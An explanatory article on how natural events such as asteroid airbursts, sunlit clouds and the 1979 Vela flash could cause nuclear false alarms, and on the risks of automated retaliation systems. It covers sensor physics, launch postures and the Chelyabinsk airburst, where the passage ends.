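# Natural false alarms and autonomous retaliation: could an asteroid, a volcano or the Sun trigger a counter-attack?

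## What is a false alarm, and how could one lead to retaliation without a human decision?

A nuclear false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening. The United States and Russia both operate early-warning systems, which use satellites, radars, computers and crews to detect and report a missile attack, and both keep hundreds of nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes. Computer faults, human mistakes and sunlight have all set off false alarms in these systems. A natural trigger is a natural event that makes a warning system report an attack. Autonomous retaliation is a counter-attack that a machine starts without a human decision at that moment. If a natural trigger caused a false alarm in a system capable of autonomous retaliation, the system could launch a nuclear strike that no one had chosen.

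Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours have mobilised against each other, and one of them, fearing a strike on its leaders, has put a computer in charge of retaliation. The computer will launch missiles if sensors report a nuclear explosion near the capital and communication with the leadership is lost. An asteroid five to ten metres across then explodes in the atmosphere above the city, producing a flash and a shock wave that rattles the buildings. At the same moment, the military communication lines, already overloaded by the crisis, fail. The sensors report the asteroid as a nuclear explosion, so both conditions are met and the computer launches the missiles.

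The computer, the rule and the coincidence are invented, but the asteroid is based on a real one. In June 2002, while India and Pakistan were on full alert, an object of about that size exploded over the Mediterranean with an energy comparable to the Hiroshima bomb. Brigadier General Simon Worden, then at US Space Command, linked the explosion to the standoff in a speech the next month. Worden (2002), in *Military Perspectives on the Near-Earth Object (NEO) Threat*, noted that if the object had arrived a few hours earlier at the same latitude, it might have exploded over Delhi or Islamabad, and that neither country had sensors able to tell it from a nuclear detonation. He repeated the warning to Congress that October, in testimony that the Acronym Institute's *Warning over Confusion Between Asteroid, Nuclear Explosions* (2002) reproduces. Worden feared that the people in charge of the weapons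 would panic, whereas the invented scenario replaces those people with an automated system.

No false alarm, natural or otherwise, is known to have caused a retaliatory strike. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that there have been no unintended nuclear explosions so far, but lists many errors that raised the risk of one. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents as virtually nonexistent, though memoirs and interviews make him fairly confident that the most serious incidents are now known.

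### The chain from sensor to weapon

A warning leads to a strike in five steps: detecting an event, judging whether it is an attack, sending a notification, deciding whether to strike, and striking. A natural event can trigger retaliation only if it passes through all five.

Detection is the easiest stage for a natural event to pass. A sensor responds to heat, light or pressure, whatever the cause, so the event only has to occur within its view and exceed a threshold. Different natural events can be mistaken for different stages of an attack. Sunlight reflected off high cloud can look like a rocket plume, which leads the system to report a launch. An exploding asteroid resembles a warhead detonating, so a system that misreads it reports an attack that has already landed.

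Crews and computers must then determine whether the signal is harmless. The standard safeguard is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics, such as infrared and radar, must agree. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, an analysis for the RAND Corporation, Barrett notes that this rule screens out errors specific to one kind of sensor. It does not protect against a fault elsewhere in the system, or against an event that looks genuine to both sensors. A natural event can pass this check only if the second sensor is absent, the same event misleads it too (a common-cause error), or the right answer comes too late. For example, after US satellites registered an asteroid explosion over the central Pacific as a possible nuclear event in October 1990, the Defense Department took several months to establish what it was.

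A mistaken signal becomes dangerous only when it is passed up the chain of command. According to the minute-by-minute account in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), American warning teams have until about the fourth minute to report no, medium or high confidence in the threat, and a medium or high rating goes to the president. Soviet computers passed some alarms up automatically. In September 1983, a false report of several American missiles apparently reached the General Staff's command post this way, before the duty officer's judgement that it was false. Notification is more likely to go wrong in a crisis. In Barrett's model, an alarm too weak to matter in quiet times then counts as serious if crews cannot resolve it before the leaders' deadline.

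At the fourth step, somebody has to believe the warning. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) explains why an accident caused by a false warning is the hardest kind to recognise. An unauthorised launch attempt departs from the normal sequence of events, so designers can anticipate and block it, but in a false warning every component works exactly as it would in a real attack. Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but that criterion does not cover a launch that follows every rule in response to a false warning. *The Author Responds* (von Hippel, 2024) makes the same distinction for the United States, between unauthorised launches and launches that are authorised but mistaken. Under autonomous retaliation, the fourth step is only a test of whether some condition holds. The people who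 wrote the condition made the decision, possibly years earlier, without knowing what event would meet it.

Finally, the weapons must be able to launch. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership had sent a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for one. American crews check authentication codes and unlock their missiles, which takes a few minutes in Blair's timeline. Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist, notes that a president who learns that the alarm was false cannot cancel an order already transmitted. A machine acting alone could launch the weapons only if these locks were already open or it had the means to open them.

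Since every step has to fail, the expected number of mistaken strikes a year, R, is a product:

R = N × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

N is the number of natural events a year that sensors detect as a possible attack. Each p is the chance that one of the later steps (telling the event apart from an attack, notifying, deciding, acting) fails, given that the steps before it have failed. These probabilities are conditional because the steps are not independent. A crisis, for example, can raise p₃, p₄ and p₅ together. In an autonomous system, p₄ is 1 for any event that satisfies the machine's rule, so better sensors or a stricter rule must provide the protection that an officer's or president's doubt once gave.

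### Four kinds of cause

False alarms can come from human error, technical faults, natural events, or harmless human activity that a system misreads. Barrett gives a well-known case of each. In 1979, a training tape played by mistake on the computers of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, and displayed a large Soviet strike. In 1980, a faulty computer chip at NORAD indicated incoming missiles. In 1983, Soviet satellites registered reflected sunlight as a missile launch. In 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked like a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators.

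Natural and technical false alarms overlap. A Soviet commission reportedly traced the 1983 alarm to software that processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting, so it was as much a technical fault as a natural event. The same is true to some extent of every natural trigger, because the system's design leads it to mistake the signal from a natural event for an attack.

Natural causes are still worth treating separately because different checks expose them. A training tape or a faulty chip can make a screen show an attack when nothing is in the sky, and operators can discover the error by checking the sensors' own data. When an asteroid explodes, the sensors detect a real event, so checking them again will only confirm that something happened. Nobody can give advance notice of a small asteroid that no telescope has seen, either.

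### How many minutes each posture allows

How thoroughly a state can check a warning depends on when it plans to fire back. Launch on warning means retaliating on sensor reports of incoming missiles, before any warhead explodes. Launch under attack, in the strict sense, means retaliating after the first explosions have been detected, while the attack is still under way. Retaliation after ride-out means absorbing the attack before striking back.

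American usage blurs the first two postures. Lewis describes the US policy of "Launch Under Attack" as an option to fire before Russian missiles destroy their targets, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) lists the phrase among the synonyms for high alert. Soviet planners distinguished between them. Gennady Khromov, a veteran of the Soviet military-industrial commission, wrote in notes published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) that an order to launch under attack could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

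The table follows Blair's timeline for a Russian missile attack on the United States. The last row falls outside that timeline and has no fixed time.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Evidence in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite sees the rocket plumes | Heat |
| 4 | Warning teams state their confidence | Heat |
| 4–10 | Officers notify and brief the president | Heat |
| 10–17 | Radars find the missiles; the president deliberates | Heat, then radar |
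| 17–20 | The president orders a launch on warning | Heat and radar |
| 27–30 | First warheads explode; launch under attack becomes possible | Heat, radar and explosions |
| Later | The attack ends; retaliation after ride-out becomes possible | All of these, and the state of the country |

Blair's schedule leaves the president about seven minutes to deliberate. Lewis estimates two to three minutes at best, von Hippel less than ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research group, at most twelve. The estimates probably differ because they start counting at different points. Russia has less time because its radars are closer to the likely targets and American submarines can fire from nearby. In a 2006 paper, Podvig estimated that Russia might get confirmation from a second kind of sensor only 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or as little as 10, compared with 20 to 25 for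 the United States.

A false alarm begins the same way as a real attack, but radars find nothing at minute ten and nothing explodes at minute thirty. A state that waits for explosions before it retaliates is therefore well protected against warnings of missiles that don't exist. This is why the Russian Nuclear Forces Project considers the alarms of 1983 and 1995 less dangerous than most accounts suggest.

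An asteroid upsets that reasoning because it produces an explosion, which launch under attack treats as proof, without any missiles. A rule that requires both a missile warning and a detonation would exclude an asteroid unless another false alarm happened at the same time. A rule that relies on explosion sensors and a loss of contact with the leadership, as in accounts of the Soviet backup system Perimeter, gives less protection, and Barrett lists a meteorite among the events that could trigger such sensors. Ride-out is the safest of the three postures here too, because half an hour after a small airburst, the city that had supposedly been attacked would still be intact.

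States have reasons for accepting the shorter deadlines. The National Security Archive traces launch on warning to the late 1950s, when American officials saw that early detection might let them fire missiles before an attack destroyed them. The posture promises retaliation even if the silos are vulnerable, which in theory also weakens the temptation to strike first. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, the retired Russian general Dvorkin (2015) urges the American and Russian presidents to abandon the posture. He calls it the riskiest choice and argues that submarines and mobile missiles guarantee retaliation anyway. Defenders reply that the president can always wait for more information, according to a summary by the Congressional Research Service (2024). That reply depends on a president being in the chain, because a machine can wait only if its rule allows it.

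Russia's current position on launch on warning is uncertain. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" of a ballistic missile launch against it or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig interprets this as allowing launch on warning, but doubts that Russia now prefers that option, because the geography that made it unattractive to Soviet planners has not changed.

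### Machines that advise, machines that wait for a veto, machines that act alone

Any step in the chain can be automated, and much of this automation stops well short of autonomous retaliation. According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), current American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and artificial intelligence could extend this to processing, verifying and presenting the information. Such a system would only advise. In the asteroid scenario, it might report to a general that the flash was probably nuclear, and the general could telephone the next town to check before acting.

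A second kind of machine acts unless a human stops it, so a false alarm leads to retaliation if the supervisor is slow, unsure or out of contact. The value of the veto depends on how quickly someone can identify the event. Worden told Congress in 2002 that American instruments could tell a natural explosion from a man-made one within a minute, as CBS News' *A Different Kind Of Asteroid Risk* reported. A veto period of five minutes might be enough with that capability, but it would be useless if identification took months, as it did for the 1990 Pacific explosion.

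A machine that acts alone offers no such interval. It appeals to states partly because it is fast and partly because it would retaliate even if their leaders were dead. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) adds a more aggressive motive, which is to make nuclear threats more effective. In its survey experiment, British members of parliament and the public found a Russian nuclear threat more credible when automation would carry it out, and they became more willing to back down. The threat is stronger because nobody can call off the attack at the last minute, but this also means that nobody could stop a launch if the explosion that triggered it was an asteroid.

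Official definitions make these distinctions differently. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That includes systems with an operator who can override them, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported, so a retaliation system with a human veto would count as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* calls supervised systems "human on the loop" and fully autonomous ones "human out of the loop". The terms may change again, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

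## How do sensors recognise a missile launch or a nuclear explosion?

Early-warning systems can detect an attack when missiles leave the ground or when warheads explode. A launch gives off heat, and the missile later appears on radar. A nuclear explosion releases light, radiation, radio waves, pressure waves and radioactive debris. Each sensor measures one of these, and computers compare the measurement with the pattern an attack would produce.

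### Missile launches

A long-range missile burns its engines for roughly three to five minutes, and satellites can detect the hot exhaust from tens of thousands of kilometres away. The United States has used Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites for this since about 1970. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how a DSP satellite distinguishes a missile from other sources of heat or light.

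The satellite measures only infrared wavelengths near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, which the hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust emit strongly. The same gases in the cold lower atmosphere absorb those wavelengths, so most of the sunlight that the ground or low cloud reflects never reaches the satellite. This absorption also delays detection by about a minute, because the satellite cannot detect the missile until it has climbed at least 10 to 15 kilometres.

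The satellite spins once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of about 6,000 detectors across the visible face of the Earth and recording it in squares roughly a kilometre wide. Its processor discards brightness that changes only gradually across the image and sends down whatever exceeds a set threshold. Computers then compare each bright square with the sweeps before and after. Between sweeps, a missile has usually moved into another square, while most natural sources have hardly moved.

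High clouds can cause false alarms because little air lies above them to absorb the sunlight they reflect. Forden and his co-authors think such a reflection was mistaken for rocket exhaust in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. A second satellite viewing from a different angle helps, because sunlight reflected straight at one satellite will miss the other. The Soviet Union apparently added such a satellite the following year.

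Under a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, an area gets the top rating for regional missile warning only if two satellites can view all of it from different angles. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the redacted version of the instruction that the command released in 2018. Newer rules may have replaced it, though Hayes argues that the basic design still holds.

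Heat shows that a rocket has taken off, but not where it is going or what it carries. Hayes cites a figure of six to twenty missiles detected on an uneventful shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the satellites, and hundreds a day during recent wars. The next step is therefore to check the missile's path. Once its engines stop, the missile coasts under gravity, so a radar that measures its position several times can calculate where it will land. American radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England do this for attacks on North America.

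Radar can track an object without being able to identify it. In the 1995 false alarm, Russian radars could measure the Norwegian rocket's height and speed, but their resolution was too low to distinguish it from a missile, according to Forden and colleagues. Radar is, however, a strong check against mistaking natural events for missiles. Sunlit cloud does not follow a ballistic path between continents. An asteroid is fast enough to worry a radar crew, but it can be told apart by its speed, because it enters the atmosphere at 11 kilometres a second or more, compared with about 7 for an intercontinental warhead.

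This protection depends on a working radar covering the right place. Strategic Command rates a sensor system "green" if it covers at least 75 percent of a threat area, so a system with the best rating can leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

The threshold determines which signals count. If it is low, the system catches faint missiles but also reports more noise. If it is high, the system reports less noise but may miss a missile. For a brightness x and a threshold T, the two error rates are:

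False-alarm rate = P(x > T, given no missile)

Miss rate = P(x < T, given a missile)

Raising T lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the chance of missing a missile. Even a tiny false-alarm rate matters, because a DSP satellite covers about 200 million squares in each sweep and makes 8,640 sweeps a day. Suppose the noise is random and follows a bell curve, and a missile is on average eight standard deviations brighter than the background. The figure of eight is invented, but the results show how steep the trade-off is.

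| Threshold (standard deviations above background) | False signals a day | Chance of missing the missile on one sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 500,000 | 0.1% |
| 6 | About 1,700 | 2% |
| 7 | About 2 | 16% |

Waiting ten seconds for a second sweep reduces both false alarms and missed missiles. Random noise rarely reappears where a moving missile would be, and the second sweep may detect a missile that the first one missed.

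Natural triggers are harder to remove than this calculation suggests, because they are not random noise. A sunlit cloud can stay bright for many sweeps, and a threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude any missile no brighter than the cloud. The system has to use movement, a second viewpoint or radar to tell them apart.

Strategic Command's instruction SI 534-16 lists aurora, solar glare and interference as the background noise in which crews must find a launch or a nuclear detonation. If noise resembles one of these events, a sensor or its operator may notify the command centres. Strategic Command can adjust how often this happens, but it accepts that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

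The acceptable number of false reports depends on how people respond to them. In regional warning, which protects troops and allies from shorter-range missiles, commanders have adopted a policy called "assured" warning. The missiles arrive so soon that they want the fastest possible report, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". This is reasonable if the response is to take shelter, since losing a few minutes to a false report is better than missing a real attack that may kill people. For warning of a strategic attack, where the response could be a nuclear strike, the instruction that describes this policy allows "little room for error".

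The two kinds of warning share satellites and ground stations, and Hayes worries that an error in a regional crisis could spread quickly to the strategic level. Hayes cites no case of this, and the two systems send their reports over separate networks. The danger would be greater if a state let reports with a threshold set for sounding sirens trigger an automated nuclear response.

### Nuclear explosions

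A nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere produces a double flash, with two peaks of light and a dip between them. *Light Flash Produced by an Atmospheric Nuclear Explosion* (Barasch, 1979), a review from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, attributes the dip to the behaviour of the shock front.

Within a microsecond, the bomb's energy heats the weapon to about ten million degrees and then the nearby air to about a million. The hot air expands behind a shock front, a thin shell of compressed air that glows intensely but is opaque, so it hides the hotter gas inside. The light emitted depends on the shell's brightness multiplied by its area. At first the area grows faster than the brightness falls, so the light rises to a first peak, then fades once cooling outweighs the growth in area. As the shell cools further, it becomes transparent, and light from the interior escapes and produces a second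 peak, which fades as the interior cools.

In a 19-kiloton test in Nevada in 1952, the light first peaked 0.3 milliseconds after detonation, dipped to a minimum at 12 milliseconds and peaked again at about 130. The second peak lasted about 100 times as long as the first and carried about 99 percent of the light energy. The timing depends on the explosion's energy and hardly at all on the bomb's design, so an optical sensor called a bhangmeter can use it to recognise a nuclear explosion and estimate its size.

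Barasch considered this signature unmistakable. To imitate even a one-kiloton explosion, the brightest known lightning would have to be 400 times more powerful and last 100 times longer. The calculation is convincing for lightning, but Barasch did not test asteroids, which can be both bright and long-lasting, though their light usually follows a different curve. The review also compares sources at the Earth's surface, whereas a bhangmeter measures only the light that reaches it, so a faint source close to the satellite can look the same as a powerful one far away.

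X-rays are useful mainly for detecting nuclear explosions at high altitude. Below about 30 kilometres, air absorbs them within metres of the bomb, according to *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of a US government handbook on weapon effects. Air also stops the gamma rays from a low explosion before they reach a satellite, but first they knock electrons out of air molecules. The moving electrons generate an electromagnetic pulse, a sharp burst of radio energy that distant receivers can detect.

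The blast also sends waves through the air, the ground and, near an ocean, the water. Except for the satellite entries, the table gives approximate arrival times at a station 1,000 kilometres away, calculated from typical wave speeds.

| Signal | Arrival time | Specific to nuclear explosions? |
|---|---|---|
| Double flash | Under a second to a satellite; about a second more to record | Nearly, if the source is on Earth and the sensor works properly |
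| X-rays and gamma rays | Under a second to a satellite | No; the Sun and distant stars also emit bursts |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A few milliseconds | No; lightning also produces radio pulses |
| Seismic waves | About 2 minutes | No; earthquakes and mining blasts produce them |
| Underwater sound | About 11 minutes | No; undersea earthquakes and eruptions produce it |
| Infrasound | About an hour | No; asteroids, volcanoes and ordinary explosions produce it |
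| Radioactive debris | Usually days | Largely; reactors can release some of the same substances |

A non-specific signal can still help if analysts have time to examine it. Seismologists, for example, compare two kinds of seismic wave that explosions and earthquakes produce in different proportions. Even this comparison can leave doubt about small events. One analysis classed a magnitude 1.5 event in North Korea in May 2010 as a nuclear explosion, but a later one concluded that it was an earthquake (*North Korean seismic event of May 2010 likely was earthquake*, 2016). In 1997, the US government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion after a seismic event beneath the Kara Sea (Arms Control Today, *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion*, 1997).

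A state planning to launch under attack can use light, radio pulses and perhaps ground shocks, but the debris that could prove a nuclear reaction had taken place would arrive days too late. A rule requiring both light and a ground shock would not exclude an asteroid unless it also covered the shape and timing of those signals.

### The Vela flash of 1979

At 00:53 UTC on 22 September 1979, Vela 6911, an American satellite built to detect secret nuclear tests, recorded a double flash. The flash appeared to come from a 3,000-mile area covering parts of the South Atlantic and Indian oceans, according to the National Security Archive. The satellite carried two light sensors, called bhangmeters, about 30 centimetres apart. The light dipped after 5 milliseconds and peaked again after 53, as expected from a nuclear explosion of one or two kilotons.

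Most officials first took the Vela event of 22 September 1979 for a nuclear test, probably by Israel, South Africa or both. A CIA-sponsored panel of scientists found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. One of its members, the physicist Richard Garwin, wrote that October that he would bet two to one on that explanation, as Burr and Cohen (2016) report in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*. The CIA put the probability of a nuclear explosion at 90 percent or more.

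The doubt came from a mismatch between the two sensors' readings. The sensors differed in sensitivity, but for a distant source their readings should keep a fixed relationship. If one reads 20 when the other reads 10, whenever the first returns to 20, the second should return to 10. The readings kept this relationship during the first flash but not the second. That suggested a source so close to the satellite that the two sensors had different views of it.

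The White House asked a panel of eight scientists, chaired by Jack Ruina, an MIT engineering professor, to investigate the flash. Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred other unexplained signals, which analysts nicknamed the "zoo". By 9 November 1979 the panel had found some non-nuclear signals that resembled nuclear ones in key respects, according to a White House memorandum, *Evening Report* (1979). In May 1980 it concluded that the flash was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". It thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. Garwin, who was also on this panel, had changed his mind.

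A small sunlit fragment can look as bright to a satellite as an explosion on Earth because it is much closer. The second flash delivered about a hundred-millionth of a watt per square centimetre to the satellite. An explosion on Earth, 110,000 kilometres away, would need to radiate roughly ten trillion watts to look that bright. A sunlit fragment a millimetre across could look equally bright from two metres away.

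It is much harder for such a fragment to produce the right sequence of light. Wright and De Geer reviewed the declassified studies in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017). To match both sensors, a single fragment would have needed a particular speed, spin and path, a tiny reflective facet and an uneven surface. One of the studies called this explanation "conceivable, but so improbable as to stress reason". The panel proposed a cloud of debris instead, but did not model it. Wright and De Geer argue that a cloud is little more plausible, because only impacts on six of the satellite's 24 solar panels could have sent debris promptly into view. Even then, most of it would have flown away from the sensors.

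Another proposed explanation for the mismatch is that a bhangmeter stopped compensating for background light once a flash triggered it, and that light could then distort the rest of the recording. This normally began after about 60 to 100 milliseconds, but in tests of Vela 6911 after the event it sometimes began after only 2 milliseconds. The satellite was old, and between 1972 and 1978 a memory fault had erased the second half of its explosion recordings. The panel therefore had no recent recording of a confirmed explosion from both sensors to compare with the second flash.

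One of their statistical arguments is weaker than they claim. In a sample of 83 zoo signals, 39 fell below their upper limit for intensity and 3 lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. They treat these properties as independent and calculate a 1.7 percent chance of finding both in one signal, then describe this as about one in 5,000. It is actually about one in 59, which is unusual but not extraordinary.

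Wright and De Geer's argument from the shape of the flash is better. The studies they reviewed found no zoo signal whose first peak resembled that of a confirmed nuclear test. Richard Muller, who served on the White House panel, disputes how unusual the signal was and recalls that double-peaked signals were common. The full set of zoo recordings would help to settle this, but Wright and De Geer found only four published examples from Vela that included readings from both sensors.

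Other evidence did not settle the matter at the time. Other satellites recorded no flash, though cloud or limited coverage could explain that. Air sampling found no fallout, and a reported detection in New Zealand rainwater proved false. John Deutch, then a senior energy official, later said the Air Force took several days to send aircraft, which he considered "chillingly bad".

The Naval Research Laboratory reached a different conclusion by analysing underwater sound. It found signals that it considered characteristic of a nuclear explosion at sea and traced them to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of Africa. Its 300-page report came out after the White House panel had finished its main report. The laboratory's report was still classified in 2019, so outside scientists have not been able to check it.

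Radioactive evidence has since strengthened the case that the flash was a nuclear test. In the second part of *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) analysed records of iodine-131 in the thyroids of Australian sheep. Nuclear fission produces iodine-131, which has a half-life of about eight days, so the iodine in samples from October and November 1979 must have been produced fairly recently. Fox News' *Radioactive sheep bolster nuclear weapon test claim against Israel, researchers say* reported that the sheep had grazed in the likely path of any fallout, where rain fell four days after the flash. This is consistent with a test but does not prove where the iodine came from. *On the Effects of a Nuclear Explosion on Stratospheric Ozone* (2022) also reports a trace of the shock wave in satellite ozone data from about 17 minutes after the flash, but it assumes that an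 explosion occurred.

A nuclear test now looks like the more probable explanation, although the experts never agreed. At the 2019 meeting, Muller put the likelihood of a nuclear event "as close to zero as it gets", while several other participants believed that Israel had tested a weapon. Cohen and Burr report in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* that a former State Department official asked whether anyone knew anything that could settle the question, and nobody did.

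An automated system would have needed a rule for handling the mismatch between the two sensors. If it accepted any double flash with the right timing, it would have reported a nuclear explosion, which would have been a false alarm if a meteoroid had caused the flash. If it also required the sensors to agree throughout, it would have rejected the signal and probably missed a real nuclear explosion.

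## How closely does an exploding asteroid resemble a nuclear explosion?

An exploding asteroid can release as much energy as a nuclear weapon. Like a weapon, it produces a bright flash, a blast wave, low-frequency sound and a ground tremor, but it brightens more slowly, moves across the sky as it burns and gives off no nuclear radiation. Sensors that measure these differences can distinguish the two within about a second, but those that register only a flash or a shock cannot, so identification may take much longer.

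### How an asteroid explodes

Rocks from space enter the atmosphere at between 11 and 73 kilometres a second. Air cannot flow out of the way at that speed, so it piles up in front of the rock as a layer of hot, compressed gas. The pressure on the rock is roughly:

Pressure = air density × speed²

Air becomes about ten times denser with every 16 kilometres of descent, so the pressure on a falling asteroid rises quickly. For an asteroid travelling at 19 kilometres a second, it reaches 0.7 megapascals (about seven times the air pressure at sea level) at a height of around 45 kilometres, and 4 megapascals at around 33 kilometres.

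Many small asteroids are too cracked to withstand the pressure of the air they fly into. *A 500-kiloton airburst over Chelyabinsk and an enhanced hazard from small impactors* (Brown, Assink and colleagues) models the asteroid that exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. In the model, the asteroid began to break at 0.7 megapascals and went through its last main break-up at about 4 megapascals. Breaking up exposes more surface to the air, so the fragments slow down and vaporise faster than an intact rock would. Most of the asteroid's kinetic energy then turns into heat, light and a shock wave over a few kilometres of height. This is called an airburst, and it involves no chemical or nuclear explosive.

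The Chelyabinsk asteroid released energy fastest at a height of about 29.5 kilometres, and at more than half that rate between 33 and 27 kilometres. It descended at a shallow angle, so it took about a second to cross that layer. A nuclear weapon releases its energy within about a microsecond.

The energy available depends on the asteroid's mass m and speed v. For a sphere of diameter D and density ρ:

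E = ½mv² = (π/12) × ρ × D³ × v²

A stony asteroid five metres across, with a density of 3,300 kilograms per cubic metre, has a mass of about 216 tonnes. At 19 kilometres a second, its kinetic energy is ½ × 216,000 × 19,000², or about 3.9 × 10¹³ joules. A kiloton of TNT is 4.184 × 10¹² joules, so the asteroid's energy is about 9 kilotons, or 43 times that of the same mass of TNT.

| Diameter | Mass | Energy at 19 km/s |
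|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1.7 tonnes | 0.07 kilotons |
| 5 metres | 216 tonnes | 9 kilotons |
| 10 metres | 1,700 tonnes | 75 kilotons |
| 20 metres | 13,800 tonnes | 600 kilotons |

Doubling an asteroid's diameter multiplies its energy by eight, and its speed matters too. Chow and Brown (2025), in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, identified 14 objects wider than about 7.5 metres that hit the atmosphere between 1994 and 2024. Their speeds ranged from 12 to 25 kilometres a second, enough to change the energy of a given rock by a factor of four.

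These energies overlap with those of nuclear weapons. Under the table's assumptions, a rock only about six metres wide would explode with as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. An explosion that powerful occurred over the Mediterranean in June 2002.

### Comparing the signals

The table compares an asteroid airburst with a nuclear explosion near the ground. The times assume that suitable sensors are working and within range.

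| Signal | Nuclear explosion | Asteroid airburst | When the difference can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Two peaks, the first within about a millisecond | Slower rise, with one or more peaks | Within a second |
| Movement | Source stays in place | Straight track, at 11 km/s or more on entry | About a second |
| Radiation and radio pulse | Gamma rays and a strong electromagnetic pulse | No gamma rays or comparable pulse | Milliseconds |
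| Blast | Spreads from a point | Spreads from a long line high in the air | A minute or more |
| Seismic waves | Blast shakes the ground | Blast shakes the ground | Little difference |
| Infrasound | Comes from one point | Comes from points along a path | Minutes to hours |
| Debris | Radioactive particles | Stones and dust | About a minute by radar, days by sampling |

Light is the best early way to tell an exploding asteroid from a nuclear explosion. The 19-kiloton Nevada test reached its first peak in brightness in 0.3 milliseconds. An asteroid moving at 19 kilometres a second travels less than six metres in that time, and the air around it barely changes over that distance, so its brightness is unlikely to jump. In *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM*, Smith, Morris and colleagues (2021) describe how a fireball, or bolide, usually brightens gradually, peaks as it starts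 to break up and then fades rapidly. Small fireballs do this in a fraction of a second, whereas the one over Chelyabinsk took several seconds.

Counting the peaks of light is not enough to tell an asteroid from a nuclear explosion, because an asteroid can break up in stages. Videos of a fireball over Alaska in April 2025 show three flashes (Scamfer, Silber and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Sensor Trajectory Reconstruction of the 24 April 2025 Alaska Fireball*). A sensor therefore needs to time the first peak, which requires fast sampling. Bhangmeters sample fast enough, but the weather satellites that Smith and colleagues used record only 500 frames a second, so a nuclear explosion would reach its first peak within a single frame.

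A fireball also moves in a straight line across the Earth, while a nuclear explosion stays where it is. But a steeply falling asteroid may remain within a single satellite pixel, which covers about eight kilometres. Two satellites can then help by measuring its height. The 14 objects in Chow and Brown's list were brightest at heights of 19 to 36 kilometres, far above where a weapon aimed at a city would explode. Height cannot rule out every nuclear attack, however, because an attacker might detonate a weapon at high altitude so that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics.

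The delay between flash and blast gives people on the ground a clue to which kind of explosion they have seen. The shock wave that damaged Chelyabinsk came from 24 to 30 kilometres up and took well over a minute to arrive, whereas the blast from a weapon exploding low over a city would reach nearby buildings within seconds. Using arrival times in 38 videos, Brown and colleagues found that the wave had come from different heights in different places, which fits a long, cylindrical shock rather than one from a single point. The standard formulas for nuclear blast also overestimated the pressure in Chelyabinsk.

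Seismic waves are much less useful for telling an asteroid explosion from a nuclear one. About 70 stations more than 4,000 kilometres from Chelyabinsk recorded ground waves from the blast. Researchers estimated the blast's energy from the strength of these waves, using records of nuclear airbursts, and got a result close to those of other methods. Seismometers can therefore show roughly how large an explosion was, but not what caused it.

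Infrasound has the same weakness if analysts use it only to estimate energy. The usual method relies on the period P of the sound wave, the time between successive peaks, because larger explosions produce longer periods. For the Alaskan fireball, Scamfer and colleagues used:

log₁₀(E) = 3.71 × log₁₀(P) − 2.07

E is in kilotons and P in seconds. The average period of 1.5 seconds gives 0.038 kilotons, or 38 tons of TNT, but the period varied so much between stations that the uncertainty range is about 2 to 187 tons. The direction of the sound is more informative, because groups of sensors can show that successive pulses came from different points along a path.

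An exploding asteroid emits no gamma rays, so it produces no electromagnetic pulse comparable to that of a nuclear explosion, and a working detector could show within milliseconds that the pulse is missing. But a missing pulse is weaker evidence than a detected one, because the detector might have failed or been out of range. Falling stones are positive evidence of an asteroid. A weather radar in Anchorage recorded falling stones 72 seconds after the Alaskan fireball faded, although researchers found the echoes only when they searched the data later.

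### Chelyabinsk, 15 February 2013

At about 9:20 a.m. local time, an asteroid roughly 19 metres across exploded near Chelyabinsk. Physics Today's *Chelyabinsk meteor bigger than thought* (2013) gives its mass as 12,000 to 13,000 tonnes, about twice the initial estimate. *Chelyabinsk airburst, damage assessment, meteorite recovery* calls it the largest airburst since 1908, when an explosion flattened forest near Tunguska in Siberia.

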